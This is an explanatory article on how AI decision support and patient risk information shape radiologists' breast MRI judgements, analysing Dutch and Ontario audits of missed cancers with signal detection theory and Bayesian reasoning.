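# How AI decision support changes radiologists' judgements, with the example of breast lesions missed on MRI

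## How a breast scan is read and how reading errors are counted

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images. In breast imaging, their central decision is whether a finding calls for a biopsy (a needle sample of the tissue) or can wait. That decision depends partly on the image and partly on what the reader knows or expects, such as an inherited cancer risk, the usual number of cancers in a day's scans, or the output of artificial intelligence (AI). AI decision support software gives the reader a mark, score, category or risk level but leaves the decision to the reader. Radiology has used simple versions for about 30 years, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies. Engineers wrote the older programs to look for particular shapes and textures, whereas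 newer ones learn the relevant features from large collections of images.

The accuracy of such software does not by itself determine how much it helps the doctor, who can ignore correct advice or follow wrong advice. For this reason, Sánchez (2026) argues in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that researchers should test the doctor and the software together. The first example is magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the breast.

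### What the reader sees on a breast MRI

For a breast MRI, the woman lies face down and still for 25 minutes or more, with her breasts in a receiving coil. The scanner takes one set of images, a pump injects a contrast agent containing the metal gadolinium into a vein in her arm, and the scanner then repeats the same images several times. In the Dutch screening programme audited in *The frequency of missed breast cancers* (Vreemann, Gubern-Merida and colleagues, 2018), it repeated them four or five times. Growing tumours form new, leaky blood vessels, so the agent escapes quickly into the surrounding tissue and the cancer brightens early and strongly (*Abbreviated MRI Protocols in Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, 2026). Radiologists call this brightening enhancement.

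Normal breast tissue can enhance too. This background enhancement seldom causes a false alarm when it looks alike in both breasts, but a patch on one side can be hard to tell from disease, according to *The Role of MRI in Breast Cancer and Breast Conservation Therapy* (2024).

Vinnicombe (2016) describes the order in which she reads a scan in *How I report breast magnetic resonance imaging studies for breast cancer staging and screening*. She first glances at the maximum intensity projection, a flat picture that keeps only the brightest point along each line through the breast, to see whether anything enhances and how much the woman moved. Next she looks at the subtraction images, which a computer makes by subtracting the images taken before the contrast injection from those taken after it, leaving only what brightened. If the woman moved in between, subtraction can create false bright bands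 or hide real enhancement, so she also checks the raw images. She then judges the background and looks for a matching abnormality on T2-weighted images, on which fluid looks bright. These may show, for instance, that a small bright spot is a harmless lymph node.

The reader then assesses shape and timing. A mass with spiky margins is more worrying than a smooth oval one. For timing, the reader plots the lesion's brightness against the minutes since injection. Under the cut-offs in the American College of Radiology (ACR) *MRI Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), enhancement is slow if the signal rises by less than 50% in the first one to two minutes and fast if it rises by more than 100%. Afterwards the signal may climb by more than another 10% (a persistent curve), stay within 10% (a plateau) or fall by more than 10% (washout). Persistent curves generally suggest a benign lesion and washout suggests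 cancer, while a plateau fits either, according to *A Gradient-Based Approach for Breast DCE-MRI Analysis* (2018). The curve also depends partly on the reader, since Vinnicombe moves a small sampling region around the lesion to look for the worst curve.

Hospitals mostly reserve MRI screening for women at raised risk. Up to 2014, the Dutch programme gave women with a lifetime breast cancer risk of at least 20–25% an MRI and a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every year. Women with a mutation in the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene, which greatly raises the risk, started at age 25, and the others at 35 or 45. Programmes differ, and Ontario's threshold is 25%, according to *Missed Breast Cancers on MRI in High-Risk Patients* (Bilocq-Lacoste, Ferre and colleagues, 2022).

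### BI-RADS and the 2% line

The reader finishes by assigning the scan a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which ACR publishes. Each category pairs an estimated chance of cancer with a next step.

| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Not applicable | More images, or comparison with earlier ones |
| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
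| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Up to 2% | Follow-up scan at 6 months, or continued surveillance at 12 |
| 4 | Suspicious | Above 2%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6 | Known, biopsy-proven cancer | Not applicable | Treatment |

The line between categories 3 and 4 matters most for what follows, because a woman in category 3 waits for a follow-up scan, while a woman in category 4 has a needle biopsy. The line is also hard to apply on MRI. Lee, Talati and colleagues (2018) point out in *BI-RADS 3* that mammography has well-established criteria for category 3 but MRI does not, and that radiologists disagree about when to use it. In most of the MRI studies they list, cancer was found in 2.5% or fewer of the category 3 findings or patients, but in one study of high-risk women it was found in 9 of 89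 (10%).

BI-RADS category 4 covers a wide range of cancer risk, so the 2025 edition lets MRI readers divide it into 4A, 4B and 4C, as mammography and ultrasound readers already did. *BI-RADS v2025* (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which biopsy found cancer in 2.5–14.2% of 4A lesions and 77.2–83.3% of 4C lesions.

A reader who puts more findings in category 4 will catch more cancers and send more healthy women for biopsy. Among 1,533 women in one MRI screening programme, 203 (13.2%) had at least one biopsy for an MRI finding that proved not to be cancer, according to *Amount of fibroglandular tissue FGT and background parenchymal enhancement BPE* (2019).

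### Counting hits and misses

Sensitivity is the share of patients with cancer whose scan the reader calls positive. Specificity is the share of patients without cancer whose scan the reader calls negative. Recall means calling a screened woman back for further tests.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on what counts as positive. In its list of changes for the 2025 edition, ACR (2025) defines a positive screening examination as one that leads to images beyond the standard protocol, which comes close to recall. An experimenter may instead count categories 4 and 5, or include category 3 as well. Including category 3 will raise sensitivity and lower specificity even if the radiologists' readings stay the same. Measuring sensitivity also requires a list of cancers from another source, since readers do not know what they missed. Vreemann and colleagues got theirs by matching the hospital's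 scans to the national cancer registry.

A cancer that was visible on the scan can be missed in two ways. In an overlook error, the reader did not notice the lesion. In an interpretation error, the reader noticed it but judged it harmless. The distinction matters because a mark on the image might prevent the first kind of error but not the second. The two are hard to tell apart in old records, though. Bilocq-Lacoste and colleagues class a lesion as overlooked if the first report did not describe it, and as misinterpreted if the report put it in category 2 or 3. But a radiologist may see a spot, dismiss it and write nothing, as Vreemann and colleagues acknowledge, so a count based on reports probably includes too many overlook errors.

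Both teams relied on retrospective review, which means re-reading an old scan once the later diagnosis is known. Reviewers who know where the cancer grew find it easier than the first reader did to see a faint spot there and call it suspicious.

### Skill and threshold

A radiologist who starts finding more cancers may have become better at telling cancer from harmless tissue, or may simply be calling more things suspicious. Sensitivity alone cannot distinguish the two, but researchers can separate them using signal detection theory, a set of methods from psychology for studying how people pick out faint signals.

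The theory assumes that every scan produces some amount of suspicion in the reader. Scans with cancer produce more on average, but the two groups overlap. Draw each group as a bell curve, both of the same width. Skill is the distance between the peaks, written d′ ("d-prime"). The decision threshold, which is how suspicious a finding must look before the reader acts on it, is a vertical line somewhere across the curves, and c gives its distance from the midpoint between the peaks:

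d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.282 and 10% becomes −1.282. A negative c means a loose threshold, and a positive c means a strict one.

A reader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a d′ of 1.282 + 1.282, or 2.56, and a c of 0. If some months later her sensitivity is 95% and her specificity is 83%, the new z values are 1.645 and −0.954, which give a d′ of 2.60 and a c of −0.35. Her skill has hardly changed, but her threshold has loosened. In 1,000 women of whom 20 have cancer, she would now find 19 of the cancers instead of 18 and raise about 167 false alarms instead of 98. Whether finding one more cancer is worth about 69 more false alarms depends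 on harms and values, which d′ does not measure.

Many experiments report a related measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On the bell-curve model, this reader's AUC is about 0.97 both times.

If the two bell curves differ in width, d′ will change even when only the threshold has moved. A more common problem is a small number of cancers. With 20 cancers in a test set, detecting one more raises sensitivity from 90% to 95% and adds 0.36 to d′ if specificity stays the same, so an apparent gain in skill may be luck.

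### When prior risk should change the verdict

A shift in a reader's threshold is sometimes a fault. For example, readers' hits and false alarms change when cancer becomes rarer or more common in the scans they read, which researchers call the prevalence effect. But the BI-RADS threshold is a probability of cancer, and that probability depends on more than how a lesion looks, so readers can be right to judge similar-looking lesions differently.

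Bayes' rule converts the chance of cancer before anyone looks at the finding (the prior) into odds and multiplies them by the finding's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is in women with cancer than in women without. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a small enhancing mass has a likelihood ratio of 3 and appears on the scans of two women whose priors are 2% and 0.5%.

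- For the first woman the odds are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204. Multiplied by 3 they become 0.0612, a probability of about 5.8%.
- For the second the odds are 0.005/0.995 = 0.0050. Multiplied by 3 they become 0.0151, a probability of about 1.5%.

The first woman belongs in category 4 and the second in category 3, although the mass on the screen is the same. The second woman's probability would pass 2% only if her finding had a likelihood ratio of a little over 4. The priors are at least realistic in size. The Dutch programme recorded 179 cancers for 9,571 screening MRIs, close to 2 per 100 scans, and standard reading found 5 cancers per 1,000 women in the Swedish mammography trial that Sánchez reviews.

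A reader who recalls a high-risk woman but not a lower-risk woman with a similar lesion may be reasoning correctly. Lee and colleagues advise radiologists to consider a patient's cancer risk when they assign category 3 on MRI, and Vreemann and colleagues suspect that readers already recall BRCA carriers for lesions they would let pass in other women. Considering risk becomes an error when the reader overestimates it or counts it twice, which could happen if an AI score already includes the woman's family history and the reader adds it again.

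Using a woman's risk to help read her scan also complicates the use of d′. When all the women have the same risk, using it changes only the reader's threshold. When their risks differ, knowing each woman's risk can raise measured accuracy even though the reader sees nothing new in the image, because risk itself helps to separate women with cancer from those without.

### What the software shows, and how readers go wrong with it

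AI output reaches the radiologist in several forms. Triage software sorts the list of scans before anyone opens them, for example by moving suspicious ones to the top. Detection programs mark places in the image. Other programs score a lesion or a whole scan, or propose a category such as a BI-RADS value. The reader chooses the threshold for a score, but the developer has largely chosen it for marks, since the program marks only what passes some cut-off.

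The timing of AI support also varies. Brady and colleagues distinguish first-reader, concurrent, second-reader and triage use. In first-reader use, the software goes through the images before the radiologist does and directs attention to certain places. In concurrent use, its output is on the screen while the radiologist reads. In second-reader use, the radiologist forms an opinion unaided, then sees the output and may revise that opinion. Second-reader use suits researchers because it records the radiologist's initial opinion. Concurrent use does not, so experimenters must also have the same or similar readers go through the cases without AI.

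Automation bias means following an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself, or despite what that check shows. A reader may recall a healthy woman because the software marked something, or miss a cancer because the software did not mark it. Evidence of the bias comes from a difference between what readers do with the wrong output and what they do without it. Agreement with a wrong output is not enough, since some cancers are so faint that the reader would have missed them anyway. Brady and colleagues warn that tiredness and short staffing may make the bias worse.

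Anchoring means staying too close to the first opinion. Sánchez lists it among the ordinary errors of clinical reasoning, and describes a pattern in which doctors anchor on the AI's output and defer to it whenever they disagree. The anchor depends on which opinion comes first. A radiologist who sees a low AI score first may lower her own estimate towards it, while one who has already written "benign" may revise her judgement too little when a high score appears.

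That second case can lead to under-reliance, which is giving AI advice less weight than its accuracy justifies. Bayes' rule again gives the appropriate weight. If a program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, an alarm from it has a likelihood ratio of 9 (0.90/0.10). By itself, an alarm would raise a woman's probability of cancer from 2% to about 15.5%, and the absence of an alarm would lower it to about 0.2%. However, the radiologist cannot just multiply these ratios by those from her own reading, because she and the program have examined the same image and will tend to make the same mistakes. The more their mistakes overlap, the less information the program adds to her reading, so she may have good reason to discount its advice somewhat.

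## Breast cancers missed on MRI in two high-risk screening programmes

A hospital can learn which cancers its radiologists missed by re-reading the last scan before each diagnosis. Vreemann and colleagues did this for the Dutch programme, at Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen. The programme scanned 2,773 women from 2003 to 2013, and 164 of them had a total of 179 cancers. Of these cancers, 48 had no earlier negative MRI to re-read, leaving 131 to review.

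A later screening MRI revealed 76 of the 131 cancers. Mammography revealed 13 in the same round as the negative MRI report. Another 16 were interval cancers, which caused symptoms between screening rounds. Pathologists found the remaining 26 in breasts that women had chosen to have removed as a precaution.

Two breast radiologists, with 8 and 12 years' experience of breast MRI, re-read each negative scan together, knowing where the cancer was, and agreed on a classification. For the 76 cancers that MRI had found, they also viewed the later scan beside the earlier one. They called a lesion visible if it was present at the site of the cancer and the first reader should have recalled the woman for it. They called it a minimal sign if something was present but a screening radiologist would probably not have acted on it, and invisible if they saw nothing. Forty-one cancers (31%) were visible,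 45 (34%) showed a minimal sign and 45 (34%) were invisible.

The reviewers also gave each lesion a BI-RADS category. Of the 41 visible lesions, 35 went into category 4, four into category 5 and two into category 3. Of the 45 minimal signs, 22 went into category 2 and 23 into category 3. Radiologists therefore "missed" 30% of the cancers if only categories 4 and 5 count, 49% if category 3 is included, and 66% if any trace on the earlier scan is enough.

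Five of the 16 interval cancers were visible, and all five were in category 4 or 5. These misses probably did the most harm, since interval cancers are usually invasive and fast-growing. Missing a cancer shortly before a preventive mastectomy matters much less, because the operation removes it anyway.

Vreemann and colleagues also report that visible findings were more common on scans of imperfect quality, but their counts only weakly support this. The reviewers found visible lesions on 7 of the 20 imperfect scans (35%) and 34 of the 111 perfect ones (31%). The larger difference was in minimal signs, which they found on 11 of the 20 imperfect scans (55%) and 34 of the 111 perfect ones (31%).

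### Why the Dutch team suspects errors of interpretation

Vreemann and colleagues think the first readers made both overlook errors and interpretation errors, but that interpretation errors could account for most of the visible lesions. They base this partly on how suspicious each lesion looked on re-reading. A radiologist who notices a category 5 lesion is unlikely to dismiss it, so the first readers probably overlooked the four lesions in that category. A first reader could have noticed any of the 35 category 4 lesions, thought it benign and left it out of the report.

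This inference rests on the lesions' appearance, and category 4 is too broad to support it well. The reviewers did not subdivide the category, so some of the 35 lesions may have looked very suspicious and others barely suspicious.

Their other argument is that first readers missed far fewer visible lesions in women with a BRCA mutation than in other women. Knowing about the mutation can change what a radiologist concludes about a spot she has already noticed, but not how bright the spot is on the scan. That would suggest the misses were errors of interpretation. But knowing about the mutation might also make her search longer and overlook less, and researchers cannot distinguish these effects by auditing old scans. Experiments that disclose the clinical history to readers on some occasions and withhold it on others are better suited to that question.

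### The difference between BRCA carriers and other women

| Last negative MRI, on re-reading | BRCA group (70 cancers) | Other women (61 cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 13 (19%) | 28 (46%) |
| Minimal sign | 23 (33%) | 22 (36%) |
| Invisible | 34 (49%) | 11 (18%) |

The BRCA group includes untested first-degree relatives of carriers, so some of these women probably had no mutation. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

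Vreemann and colleagues attribute it to a lower recall threshold, which they suspect readers apply to carriers. A lower threshold could produce the numbers in the table. Suppose a small mass first appears on a woman's 2010 scan. If the radiologist recalls her, the diagnosis comes in 2010 and the auditors re-read her 2009 scan, which may show nothing. If the radiologist lets the mass pass, the diagnosis comes in 2011 and the auditors find the mass on the 2010 scan. Each early recall thus moves a case out of the visible row, often into the invisible one.

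Faster tumour growth could produce the same table without any change in how radiologists read scans. Tilanus-Linthorst, Obdeijn and colleagues (2007), in *BRCA1 mutation and young age predict fast breast cancer growth*, concluded from three national MRI screening trials that tumours grow quickly in women with BRCA1 mutations and in young women. According to *Hereditary breast cancer growth rates and its impact on screening policy* (2005), fast growth is to be expected in carriers because their tumours are mostly high grade, meaning the cells look very abnormal under the microscope. Vreemann and colleagues also mention fast growth, but as a further reason for radiologists to lower their threshold.

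Researchers usually express tumour growth as a doubling time, the time a tumour takes to double in volume. For example, a cancer might be 10 mm across when it is found 300 days after a negative scan. If its doubling time were 100 days, its volume would have doubled three times since that scan, an eightfold increase. Because diameter grows with the cube root of volume, the tumour would have been 5 mm across at the time of the scan. If the doubling time were 50 days, the volume would have doubled six times, a 64-fold increase, and the tumour would have been 2.5 mm across.

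That difference can determine whether the tumour is visible. Lesions under 3 mm may live on nutrients that diffuse in from the surrounding tissue, without growing new blood vessels, in which case they would not enhance (Peters, Tsai and Peters, 2018, *Large Non-enhancing Breast Cancer on Breast Magnetic Resonance Imaging*). So the slower tumour might appear as a faint spot on the earlier scan, while the faster one might not be visible yet.

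Age also fits this explanation. Women with invisible cancers were on average 44 years old at diagnosis, and those with visible cancers were 52. Vreemann and colleagues attributed the difference to carriers being younger, but if being young is itself associated with faster tumour growth, age could be part of the cause.

### Testing the two explanations

Excluding the invisible cancers is a crude way to remove tumours that were not yet there at the earlier scan. Vreemann and colleagues did not do this, but it can be done from their counts. Among cancers with any sign on the earlier scan, 13 of 36 were classed as visible in the BRCA group (36%) and 28 of 50 in the other women (56%). This narrows the gap from 27 percentage points to 20. A chi-square test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold.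 The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 41 points, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a very large one.

Even with more cancers, this calculation could not separate the effect of fast growth from that of a lower threshold. Fast growth also makes the tumours present on the earlier scan smaller, which turns some visible lesions into minimal signs, so the remaining 20 points might still be due to growth. A lower threshold could also have removed some minimal signs from the carriers' column, because the Nijmegen radiologists biopsied some category 3 lesions. That would make the effect of the threshold look smaller than it was.

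Six of the 45 invisible cancers showed up on a mammogram from the same screening round, and surgeons removed ten more in preventive mastectomies, on average less than three months after the MRI. Nearly all of these 16 must already have been in the breast at the time of the MRI, even though it did not show them. Peters and colleagues describe a woman with a 42 mm invasive cancer that did not enhance at all, and two breast radiologists agreed that her MRI showed nothing suspicious. If carriers chose preventive mastectomy more often, as seems likely, some of their extra invisible cancers may be small early tumours that MRI could not show, rather than the result of growth or a lower threshold.

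False alarms provide a better test of the threshold explanation. If radiologists recalled carriers on weaker evidence, they should also have recalled more carriers who turned out to be healthy. Vreemann, van Zelst and colleagues (2018), in *The added value of mammography in different age-groups of women*, counted false-positive recalls in the same programme over the same years, in 6,553 screening rounds that included both MRI and mammography. These are their rates for MRI:

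| Age | BRCA group, false recalls per 1,000 examinations | Other women, false recalls per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 75 | 105 |
| 40–50 | 47 | 82 |
| 50–60 | 44 | 40 |
| 60 and over | 11 | 34 |
| All ages | 57 | 66 |

BRCA carriers had fewer false alarms than the others overall and in every age group but one. The overall difference could be due to chance, but a much looser threshold for carriers should have produced more false alarms, and there is no sign of that. Biopsies that found no cancer were also less common among carriers, at 42 per 1,000 examinations compared with 49 in the others.

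The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two groups differ in more than their mutations. The other women include 515 who had already had breast cancer, and scars from treatment may produce more harmless enhancement. First screening rounds also produce more false alarms than later ones, and they made up 1,282 of the other women's 3,945 examinations and 744 of the carriers' 2,608. *Influence of risk category and screening round on the performance*, by Vreemann, Gubern-Mérida and colleagues, reports that the programme's specificity was 85.1% in first rounds and 96.5% in later ones. On those figures, the extra first rounds would explain at most about half of the nine additional false alarms per 1,000 examinations. Radiologists may therefore have judged individual lesions more strictly in carriers while finding fewer doubtful ones.

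The sensitivity figures are also evidence against the threshold explanation. A looser threshold should catch more cancers, but in the same paper the programme's sensitivity was lowest for BRCA1 carriers, at 81.3% compared with 90.0% overall, excluding cancers found only at preventive mastectomy. Fast growth could explain this, since a looser threshold can't catch a tumour that appears and causes symptoms between yearly scans.

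Neither result rules out some adjustment by the readers. Of the biopsies radiologists ordered, 38% found cancer in BRCA1 carriers and 29% in BRCA2 carriers, but only 14% in women with a family history and no mutation. Vreemann and colleagues use these figures to warn against simply lowering the threshold for women without a mutation, because many more of them would then have biopsies for harmless lesions. But the figures are averages over all biopsies, so they do not show the chance of cancer in the least suspicious lesion that a radiologist still sends for biopsy, which is what matters for the threshold.

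### The Ontario study

Bilocq-Lacoste and colleagues instead started from cancers that MRI had eventually found. They searched a database of 22,000 breast MRIs from 2005 to 2020 for high-risk women who had a cancer diagnosed within three months of a category 4 or 5 MRI and an earlier MRI in category 1, 2 or 3. After exclusions, 104 women remained. The two scans were 11 months apart on average. A radiologist in specialist training reviewed every case and discussed it with her supervisor.

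She could see the cancer on the earlier scan in 77 of the 104 women (74%). Based on the first reports, the researchers classed 51 of these as overlooked and 26 as misinterpreted; the first reader had put those 26 in category 2 or 3. They call the 27 cancers with nothing on the earlier scan "interval cancers", although in the Dutch study that term means a cancer that caused symptoms between screening rounds.

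No single feature of a lesion went with being missed. The researchers compared volume, margins, distribution, T2 signal and enhancement, as well as the hormone and growth-factor receptors on the tumour cells, and found no significant association. They did record a likely cause for each miss:

| Likely cause | Missed cancers |
|---|---|
| *Overlooked (51)* | |
| Strong background enhancement | 24 |
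| Smaller than 5 mm | 21 |
| Faint enhancement | 6 |
| *Misinterpreted (26)* | |
| Benign features, such as smooth margins or a bright T2 signal | 10 |
| No change in size over a long time | 8 |
| Site of an earlier biopsy or operation | 6 |
| Many lesions in the breasts | 2 |

These causes are the reviewers' judgements after the fact. They attributed the 24 cases in that row to background enhancement, but it was no more common among the missed cancers than among the others, so these cases do not prove that it causes misses. The sorting is also not entirely consistent, because the researchers write elsewhere that the first reader misinterpreted only four of the six lesions at an old biopsy or operation site.

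On the earlier scan, 17 of the missed lesions already showed washout, the enhancement curve that most suggests cancer. Others had become more suspicious by the time of diagnosis, with 14 of 28 plateau curves changing to washout and 14 of 22 persistent curves changing to a plateau or washout. Bilocq-Lacoste and colleagues suggest that radiologists should consider a biopsy more readily when a curve changes in this way. But their study included only cancers, so it cannot show how often harmless lesions change in the same way, or how many unnecessary biopsies the advice would cause.

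The results for BRCA carriers help with the question the Dutch figures left open. The cancer was visible on the earlier scan in 16 of 27 BRCA1 carriers (59%), compared with 61 of the 77 other women (79%). This difference holds only for BRCA1, although the paper's abstract describes it as one between BRCA carriers and non-carriers. The cancer was visible in 22 of 26 BRCA2 carriers (85%), more often than in the other women, but that difference could easily be chance. If no woman carried both mutations, the cancer was visible in 38 of 53 carriers (72%) and 39 of 51 non-carriers (76%).

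A radiologist who lowers her threshold for known carriers would presumably do so for both mutations, since both greatly raise the risk, whereas the evidence for fast growth is clearest for BRCA1. The Ontario results therefore fit fast growth better than a lower threshold. Bilocq-Lacoste and colleagues also attribute the BRCA1 result to aggressive tumours, although they could not link it to one tumour type. Half of the BRCA1 carriers' cancers were basal-like, an aggressive type, compared with 13% in other women, but basal-like cancers were not more or less likely to be missed.

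Growth probably explains more of the Dutch gap than the threshold does, at least for BRCA1 carriers. Neither team could observe what the first readers would have decided without knowing about the mutation, so the threshold may still explain some of the gap.

### Why the two studies disagree about the kind of error

Vreemann and colleagues suspect mostly interpretation errors, while Bilocq-Lacoste and colleagues count two overlook errors for every interpretation error. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team classified the errors. The Dutch team inferred the type of error from how suspicious the lesion looked on re-reading. The Canadian team relied on the first report, which may not mention a spot that the reader saw and dismissed. The Canadian method therefore gives a rough upper limit for overlook errors, 66% of the missed cancers in Ontario. Assuming that readers overlooked only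 the category 5 lesions gives a rough lower limit, 10% of the visible missed cancers in Nijmegen.

The teams also counted different lesions as missed. In Ontario, any mass, focus or other enhancement that stood out from the background on the earlier scan counted, so the 77 include faint traces that the Dutch reviewers would have called minimal signs. Readers are most likely to overlook tiny and faint lesions. When minimal signs are included for both programmes, the overall figures are close, with 74% of the Ontario cancers and 66% of the Dutch ones leaving some trace.

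Bilocq-Lacoste and colleagues offer another reason, to explain why an earlier study by Pages and colleagues found more interpretation errors than overlook errors. Because their own centre has good access to MRI-guided biopsy, its radiologists may put a doubtful lesion in category 4 where others would choose category 3, so fewer of the lesions they notice end up as misinterpreted cancers. If so, the share of interpretation errors would vary between hospitals, depending partly on how easily they can do a biopsy.

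Some delays fit neither class. Maxwell, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *False-negative MRI breast screening in high-risk women*, reviewed 23 British women with breast cancer who had had an MRI in the two years before diagnosis. Ten had a delay that the hospital could perhaps have avoided. In five women the screening reader had missed the cancer, but in seven the failure came at assessment, the further tests after something had raised suspicion (some women fell into more than one group). At assessment, doctors were falsely reassured by normal mammograms or ultrasound, or relied too much on repeating the MRI a few months later, so the reader of the scan may have done nothing wrong. The audit is small, but it agrees with the Ontario study that an area of enhancement can stay the same from one scan to the next and still be cancer.

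### How hindsight inflates the count

A reviewer who knows where a cancer grew can find a faint spot more easily, but she also knows that the spot became cancer and has to guess how suspicious it would have seemed otherwise. Because every woman whose scans she reviews has cancer, she can call a faint spot suspicious without ever raising a false alarm. Her threshold for suspicion can drift downwards, and there are no healthy women's scans to reveal the change.

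Bilocq-Lacoste and colleagues looked at the earlier and later scans together, so even very subtle lesions counted as missed. They accept that this probably affected their results. In Nijmegen, the reviewers also worked with images that software had corrected for movement.

Norwegian researchers measured this effect on mammograms in *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005). Six radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 231 women with interval cancers in several ways. For the blinded reviews, the researchers mixed in mammograms from 117 women with screen-detected cancers and 373 women without cancer. Reading alone and blinded, the radiologists classed 19.9% of the interval cancers as missed. When they knew the outcome and reached a consensus, much as the Dutch MRI reviewers did, they classed 33.8% as missed. Under the strictest rule, a cancer counted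 as missed only if at least four of the six radiologists called the mammogram probably malignant or worse, and 1.3% met it.

If knowing the outcome inflated the Dutch MRI figure in the same proportion, the share of visible cancers would fall from 31% to about 18%. This is only a rough estimate because the effect may differ for MRI. Blinded review also does not fully reproduce daily work. Nearly half of the women in the Norwegian set had cancer, and readers who expect many cancers may call more scans suspicious than they would in ordinary screening.

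Hindsight is less likely to distort the comparison between BRCA carriers and other women, because the reviewers knew the outcome in both groups. It would do so only if the reviewers treated the groups differently, for instance because they knew which women had a mutation.

Vreemann and colleagues answer the hindsight objection with a detection program that was not given the outcome. In an earlier experiment, their group ran it on the scans of 40 of the same cancers and on 120 normal scans. The program marked 71% of the lesions that the reviewers had called visible and 31% of the minimal signs. It marked 82% of the same cancers on the later scans taken at diagnosis. The reviewers' labels therefore reflect something in the images. But the program also put an average of four false marks on each normal scan, so a first reader would have had to pick the right mark from several wrong ones. The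 experiment did not show whether she would have acted on that mark.

According to Health Imaging's *AI model spots up to 30% of breast cancers missed on MRI*, researchers who have since trained an AI model to re-read negative MRIs also caution that retrospective studies benefit from hindsight. They cite such studies in which 34–47% of cancers were already present on an earlier MRI, and newer ones with figures of up to 75%.

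### Newer audits

The Ontario study appears to be the latest sizeable audit in which radiologists re-read negative breast MRIs from high-risk women. A more recent series from a cancer centre in Brazil, *Analysis of the indications for and results of breast cancer screening*, followed 464 women for at least a year after their MRI and recorded five cancers within that year. Three were early cancers confined to the milk ducts that showed only as specks of calcium on a mammogram, so re-reading the MRI might not have revealed them. One of the other two was a fast-growing type of tumour, 16 mm across, found in a BRCA1 carrier ten months after her scan.

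Methods of re-reading have developed further in mammography and tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that takes X-rays from several angles. In the Dutch study *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis*, two radiologists independently reviewed each woman's previous screening mammogram, at first without seeing the mammogram that had led to her recall. However, reviewers still often have full knowledge of the outcome. For *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, three Norwegian radiologists met in August 2025 and classified interval cancers with access to the later images and the biopsy site.

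In the Norwegian trial reported in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, five radiologists first scored 110 negative examinations blinded. In 53 of them, all five saw nothing suspicious in either breast, so they counted these as truly negative and did not review them again. They then discussed the other 57 with the later images available and decided whether the first reader had missed something obvious. Neither the Nijmegen nor the Ontario review had such a blinded step.

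## What changes when readers know the patient's risk or expect more cancer

To find out how knowing a patient's risk affects radiologists' decisions, researchers can have the same radiologists read the same images twice, once with the clinical history and once without it. An audit of old scans cannot show what a radiologist would have decided without that information. Joann Elmore and colleagues used this method with mammograms in a 1997 study in JAMA.

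In the University of Washington's *Interpreting mammograms* (1996), ten radiologists read mammograms from 100 women twice, five months apart. For half of the women, they received a detailed history the first time and only the woman's age the second time. For the other half, they received the age first and the history second. The radiologists did not know that they were seeing the same mammograms again, or what the researchers were measuring. The researchers called a history "alerting" if the woman had noticed something abnormal, such as a lump or nipple discharge, or had a family history of breast cancer.

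Alarming histories led the radiologists to recommend more follow-up tests for women who did not have cancer, and histories with nothing alarming falsely reassured them about women who did. Both errors would follow if readers lowered their threshold for recommending tests after an alarming history and raised it after a reassuring one. But readers who did this should also find more cancers in women with alarming histories and raise fewer false alarms in the rest, so the two errors alone do not show that the history made readers worse overall. Elmore said that radiologists who know the history are "much less accurate", although the university also describes the effect as small.

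Elmore's team showed five of the cases a third time with a false history. On average, four of the ten radiologists changed their diagnosis and one changed a recommendation about biopsy. Radiologists sometimes change their minds on a second look without new information, so the false history may not explain all of these changes. The team concluded that radiologists should look at the mammogram and form a first impression before they read the history. They did not want to withhold the history, because a lump can affect which extra images the radiologist asks for.

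### Symptoms, and where they are

Other experiments found that clinical information helps. Houssami, Irwig and colleagues (2004), in *The influence of clinical information on the accuracy of diagnostic mammography*, studied women aged 25 to 55 at a clinic for breast symptoms. They included all 240 who had cancer and 240 of similar age who did not. Two radiologists each reported the mammograms without any clinical information, then re-read them knowing the type and site of each woman's symptoms but not how suspicious the examining doctor had been. The last two columns of this table give d′ and c, calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities.

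| Reader | Told the symptoms? | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | No | 71.3% | 87.1% | 1.69 | 0.28 |
| First radiologist | Yes | 75.8% | 85.4% | 1.75 | 0.18 |
| Second radiologist | No | 73.8% | 87.9% | 1.81 | 0.27 |
| Second radiologist | Yes | 75.4% | 89.2% | 1.92 | 0.28 |

The first radiologist found about 11 more of the 240 cancers and raised about four more false alarms. Most of that change came from a looser threshold. The second found about four more cancers and raised about three fewer false alarms, with almost no change in threshold, but chance could explain both differences. Across all thresholds, Houssami and colleagues measured a small but significant gain in accuracy of about 2% for each radiologist. Some of this gain may be real skill, because a radiologist who knows where the lump is can look harder there. Some may come from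 practice, since the radiologists always read with symptom information after reading without it.

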